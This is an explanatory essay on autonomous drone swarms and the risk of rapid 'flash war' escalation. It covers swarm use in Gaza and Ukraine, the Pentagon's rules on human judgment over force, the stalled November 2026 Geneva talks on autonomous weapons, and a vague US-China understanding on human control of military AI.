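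The Soviet system Perimeter, nicknamed "Dead Hand", fits this argument. Accounts of it differ, but it was apparently meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions during a crisis and contact with the military command failed, officers in a bunker would receive authority to launch. In theory, this meant Soviet leaders did not have to launch hastily on an uncertain warning, but a false detection could have been catastrophic.

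Machines that never back down could also make threats more convincing, but only if the other side believes they are programmed that way. Horowitz imagined the American blockade of Cuba with autonomous ships programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the line. Kennedy could not have proved how the ships were programmed without letting the Soviets inspect the code. Scharre adds that leaders might be more careful around weapons they consider unpredictable. That works only if they do not underestimate the risk, and nobody has enough experience with these weapons to judge it well.

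Some automation would give people more time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that machine speed and excessive trust in automation, which Patriot operators had shown, could cause unintended escalation. But they also expect autonomous systems, used properly in nuclear operations, to reduce accidents and give leaders longer to decide. The same applies to a swarm that only finds and identifies targets and leaves the attack to people.

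The danger is also smaller when only one side has autonomous swarms. Altmann and Sauer accept that the escalation they describe requires both sides to have them. But a state might go to war more readily against an enemy without swarms, so the weaker side is not necessarily safer.

### Remedies, but no speed limit

Altmann and Sauer wanted states to ban autonomous weapons before the weapons spread. They knew that verification would be difficult, because an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one can look identical, so they proposed that each weapon carry a secure recorder that investigators could check after a suspicious attack. They also considered a narrower agreement to keep swarms apart and put nuclear forces off limits to them. Such an agreement would address flash war more directly, but they thought states would refuse to give up so much military capability.

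In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre called a complete ban unrealistic and suggested three narrower measures. The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. He thinks states might accept this because such weapons are more repugnant and less useful than those that attack tanks or ships. This ban could save many lives, but it would still allow swarms to fight other swarms, which is where a flash war is most likely to begin.

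He also wants the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to keep nuclear decisions under human control and define clearly what that means, building on an initial understanding between the United States and China. This would give people a chance to stop a conventional flash war before it became nuclear, if they had reliable information and time to think, but it would not prevent such a war.

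Independent cross-checks are meant to provide that information. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, and ground radars had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Scharre proposes checking dangerous alerts with separate algorithms trained on separate data. If two systems each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in a million times, but the second system adds almost no protection if they share a flaw.

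But a cross-check takes time. Petrov had minutes, but with two swarms 500 metres apart there would be only seconds, so software would have to do the checking and people would still be too late. Some have suggested limiting the speed of war. Scharre finds the idea appealing, but told Rodriguez, "I don't know how you do that in practice".

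## Swarms in use and rules on human control, 2021 to November 2026

A speed limit on war would matter only once armies had swarms fast enough to require it. The few swarms used in combat so far have been small, and people seem to have decided whether to attack. How well each case fits Scharre's argument depends on whether the drones cooperated, how many of them one person directed, and who approved the attack.

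### Gaza, May 2021

The first known use of a drone swarm in combat was in May 2021, when a company of Israeli paratroopers used groups of drones to find targets in Gaza. According to TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat*, one of the company's commanders later described the operation to the Israeli news site Walla. The news site Defense Update reports that the company carried out more than 30 missions, in which it destroyed dozens of targets several kilometres beyond the border.

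Kallenborn, in Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021), calls Israel's drones over Gaza a true swarm because they coordinated their searches. He thinks there were only a few of them, and he saw no sign that they chose whom to kill. Soldiers at the company's command post assessed each target before a strike, and at least some of the fire came from mortars and ground-based missiles. It is unclear how many drones each soldier directed. The Modern War Institute at West Point wrote that "not much is known about the event".

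The company's place in the chain of command is better documented. A request to fire on a target a drone has spotted can take hours to pass up the chain, and the target may be gone by then. Israel therefore let company commanders approve attacks themselves, including those by supporting artillery and aircraft. Scharre expected this kind of flatter chain of command, but Israel achieved it by giving a junior officer more authority. The company also depended heavily on the layers above it. Its network combined the drones' pictures with intercepted communications and Israeli intelligence agencies' files, which no company could have collected for itself.

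### Small swarms in Ukraine

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that comes closer to what Scharre described. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on how soldiers use it. A typical mission uses three drones. One scouts ahead, identifies the target and plots a route. The other two are large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs along a trench. They coordinate with each other when to attack and in what order. The group adjusts if one drone's battery runs low.

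These drones cooperate, but only in small groups. By September 2025 units had flown up to eight at once in combat and 25 in tests, and Swarmer was preparing a test with 100. With early versions of the software, the drones sent one another so much information that they overloaded their network. Larger groups could make this worse. If every drone communicated with every other, three drones would need three links and 25 would need 300.

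A Swarmer crew has three people, a planner, a navigator and an operator, for a job that used to take nine. With three drones in the air, that is one person per drone. If the same crew could manage eight drones, each person would account for nearly three, and with 25, about eight. Even that is far fewer than the 174 vehicles a single user controlled in DARPA's OFFSET experiment.

Who approves the attack is harder to establish. In Cherevko's summary, the operator marks out a search area and tells the drones to attack once they have located a target. If that order comes before anyone has looked at the target, the swarm is an autonomous weapon. Swarmer maintains that humans must authorise any attack, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, and *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) describes an operator who studies what the drones have found, confirms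 the target and makes the final decision. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a person approves each attack.

Fink and Westlake, who write as developers of the system, also say that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. That figure comes from the company, which also uses it in publicity, and is not a count of cooperative swarm attacks. One Ukrainian officer told the Journal that his unit had used the swarm system just over 100 times in about a year. At that rate, roughly 400 units would have had to use it throughout the period to reach 100,000. Unless other units used it far more often, most of the missions were probably simpler than swarm attacks.

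### The rest of the drone war

In his October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Scharre said that tens of thousands of drones were at the front in Ukraine, but that people controlled most of them remotely and the drones were not really cooperating. He added that even drones that could each find their own target would be very different from drones that work together.

Later assessments agree with him. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, writes that live-fire trials have demonstrated swarms to some extent, but that neither side has used them on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. He prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for existing systems. A 2007 study predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, and Tollast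 says one person can now control 100. That supports Scharre's claim about the span of control, even without true swarms. But Tollast also notes that each Ukrainian drone operator relies on drivers, engineers, communications specialists and people who assemble the bombs, and better control software does not replace any of them.

Artem Veselov, writing for the Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi in *Drone Swarms: Where Tactics End and Strategy Begins* (2026), finds that Ukraine has drones that cooperate, but not in large numbers, while Russia sends hundreds of Shahed attack drones at a time, mixed with decoys that use up the defenders' ammunition. The Shaheds are massed drones rather than a cooperating swarm. They generally fly assigned routes, and Veselov knows of no public evidence that they share out targets or reorganise after losses. Some of the decoys may relay communications, which would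 be a step towards a more capable system.

Tollast sees some evidence that Russia's salvos of hundreds are less efficient than smaller ones, and he links this to a lack of good planning software. If he is right, large numbers lose some of their value without coordination, as one would expect from Scharre's argument.

The war's most famous drone attack was not a swarm either, because its drones did not cooperate. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from hiding places deep inside Russia against bombers on their airfields. Veselov attributes the success to eighteen months of planning and deception. People piloted the drones remotely, but according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, each drone could also finish the attack alone. If its signal failed, software compared the camera's picture with stored images of bombers and steered the drone into a weak point. A human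 was therefore in the loop only while the drone's link held. Anyone who judges drones only by whether they form a swarm would miss this autonomy.

Only Ukraine is known to have used cooperating drones in the war, and only in small groups, so two swarms have not yet fought each other. The war therefore offers little evidence for or against flash war.

### Forces still preparing

On 16 September 2026, the US Army photographed drones synchronising before a "swarm flight" at Fort Bragg, during the XVIII Airborne Corps' exercise Scarlet Dragon 26-3. The photograph does not show whether the drones exchanged messages in flight, since drones can follow a synchronised plan without doing so, as Veselov notes. Because it was taken before take-off, it also does not show how many drones one soldier directed or who would have approved an attack.

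There are good reasons for the Army's slow progress. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) draws on his experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American and Ukrainian experts. He finds that drone autonomy still requires a lot of work from pilots. Decades of military dominance have left the United States with settled habits, slow procurement and a weakened industrial base. He writes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes on Iran but brought no strategic success and did not change how the United States fights.

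A major war would remove many of these obstacles, but Steckler thinks it might then be too late. The United States would need substitutes for Chinese drone components, and these substitutes do not yet exist. It would also have to redesign its doctrine, units, training and supply. Scharre presented a change in command as the most important result of swarming. If Steckler is right, that change also has to come early, because an army that buys thousands of drones but keeps its old organisation will not get full use out of them.

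In *The Art of Swarming*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jensen (2026) is more hopeful. Cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces for an attack, and Jensen argues that swarms can make offensives viable again if they come with a clear operational concept. This is plausible because a swarm can converge from many directions without first assembling in one place. But his examples are hypothetical American operations in Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics, and the defenders could have swarms too.

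A US Air Force think tank has concluded that the Chinese military is also well along in developing coordinated attacks by large numbers of small drones (Washington Times, 2025). The think tank relied on Chinese military writings and media, which are better evidence of ambition than of performance. In *Learning Without Bleeding*, Lee and Bondar (2026) describe how China studies the war in Ukraine and applies the lessons to its training, purchases and force structure. Steckler describes this kind of organisational work as difficult in the United States. Videos of huge Chinese drone formations are much weaker evidence, because some of them show pre-programmed light shows, as Tollast notes.

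### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officers often say that a human will remain in the loop, and SAN's article describes this as US policy, but Scharre, who led the drafting of the original directive, told Rodriguez that it is not.

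The Congressional Research Service explains in its primer that what is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. Human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. For example, after checking that a valley contains no friendly or civilian vehicles, a commander might send a swarm to destroy tanks there for one hour. Nobody would approve the individual attacks, so there would be no human in the loop, but the commander may still have exercised enough judgment to satisfy the directive.

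Other requirements limit what the commander can send. The Pentagon must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep its attacks within the intended time and area, or else break off or request its operator's input. Senior officials must also approve most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before fielding. Testing is probably the hardest requirement for a swarm to meet, because its members can affect one another in far more ways than anyone can test.

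In October 2026 the directive was still the standard reference for the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Congress was considering much more detailed rules. The Senate's annual defence bill, still a draft in mid-October, contained dozens of pages on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Pentagon also set up an Autonomous Warfare Command that month.

### How autonomous is a swarm?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, criticise how people talk about such rules. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), they argue that autonomy is a matter of degree. By autonomy they mean how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and attacking targets, which depends partly on its technology and partly on how people use it. The term "autonomous weapon"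 can make one person think of a cruise missile that works without GPS and another of a machine that decides whom to kill.

They also separate three decisions that people tend to merge in the debate: whether to begin an operation, which targets to pursue, and how to use a particular weapon against them. An AI program that recommends targets to a commander helps with the second decision and is not itself a weapon. An autonomous weapon has discretion only over the third. People may therefore have made many decisions before anyone launches a weapon with no human in the loop.

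The degree of human control matters because a person can approve an attack and still leave a swarm a great deal of discretion. In a three-drone mission like those in Ukraine, an operator might confirm one trench and leave the timing to the drones. That approval could release up to 50 small bombs from two of the quadcopters, all on a place the operator had chosen. If an operator instead approved a search for vehicles across several square kilometres by 25 drones, 24 of them carrying up to 25 bombs each, one approval could release up to 600 bombs on targets that nobody had seen.

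To measure discretion, regulators would also have to assess the swarm as a whole, including its size, the area it may search and how long it may operate. When drones divide up targets by auction, no single drone decides which targets the group will attack, so an inspector who examined each drone separately could conclude that none of them had much autonomy. Horowitz and Kahn do not draw this conclusion about swarms, but it follows from their argument.

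Their approach suits a military that has to decide how thoroughly to test a weapon. It is less helpful for a treaty, because a ban has to draw a line, and a government can always place its swarm just below it. Scharre's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people partly avoids this problem by drawing the line at the target. A ban on autonomous weapons would still miss some swarms. Kallenborn pointed out in 2021 that such a ban would probably not have covered the Israeli swarm in Gaza, because people made the decisions to kill.

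### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 members. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, was to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The International Committee of the Red Cross, supported by the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo, had also asked for binding rules within a year. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria among the countries that wanted rules.

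Russia objected from the first day, when it blocked the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union. The talks had to continue informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

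Løvold's account of the last days shows how supporters of a treaty gave ground.

| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
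| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 in the morning. A group of government experts will work on the instrument by consensus and report in 2028. The instrument might become binding or remain optional. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries seeking rules had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

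Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States. His evidence against Russia is stronger, because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" even after the others had given up nearly everything else. The United States helped weaken the text, but he does not show that it would have blocked the 2:00 version on its own.

He concludes that states that want rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. They could do so without Russia's consent, as other states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, although the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could protect many civilians, but it would do little to prevent a flash war between countries that refused to sign.

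### An understanding without a text

An agreement between the United States and China could directly affect two of those countries. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported his remarks and noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader phrase that does not mention military decisions.

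If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes beyond nuclear weapons, the subject of an earlier understanding that Scharre had hoped to build on. But "involved" is broad enough to cover both an officer who approves each strike and a commander who sends a swarm into a valley for an hour and waits for it to come back. Without a text, neither government has committed itself to either meaning.
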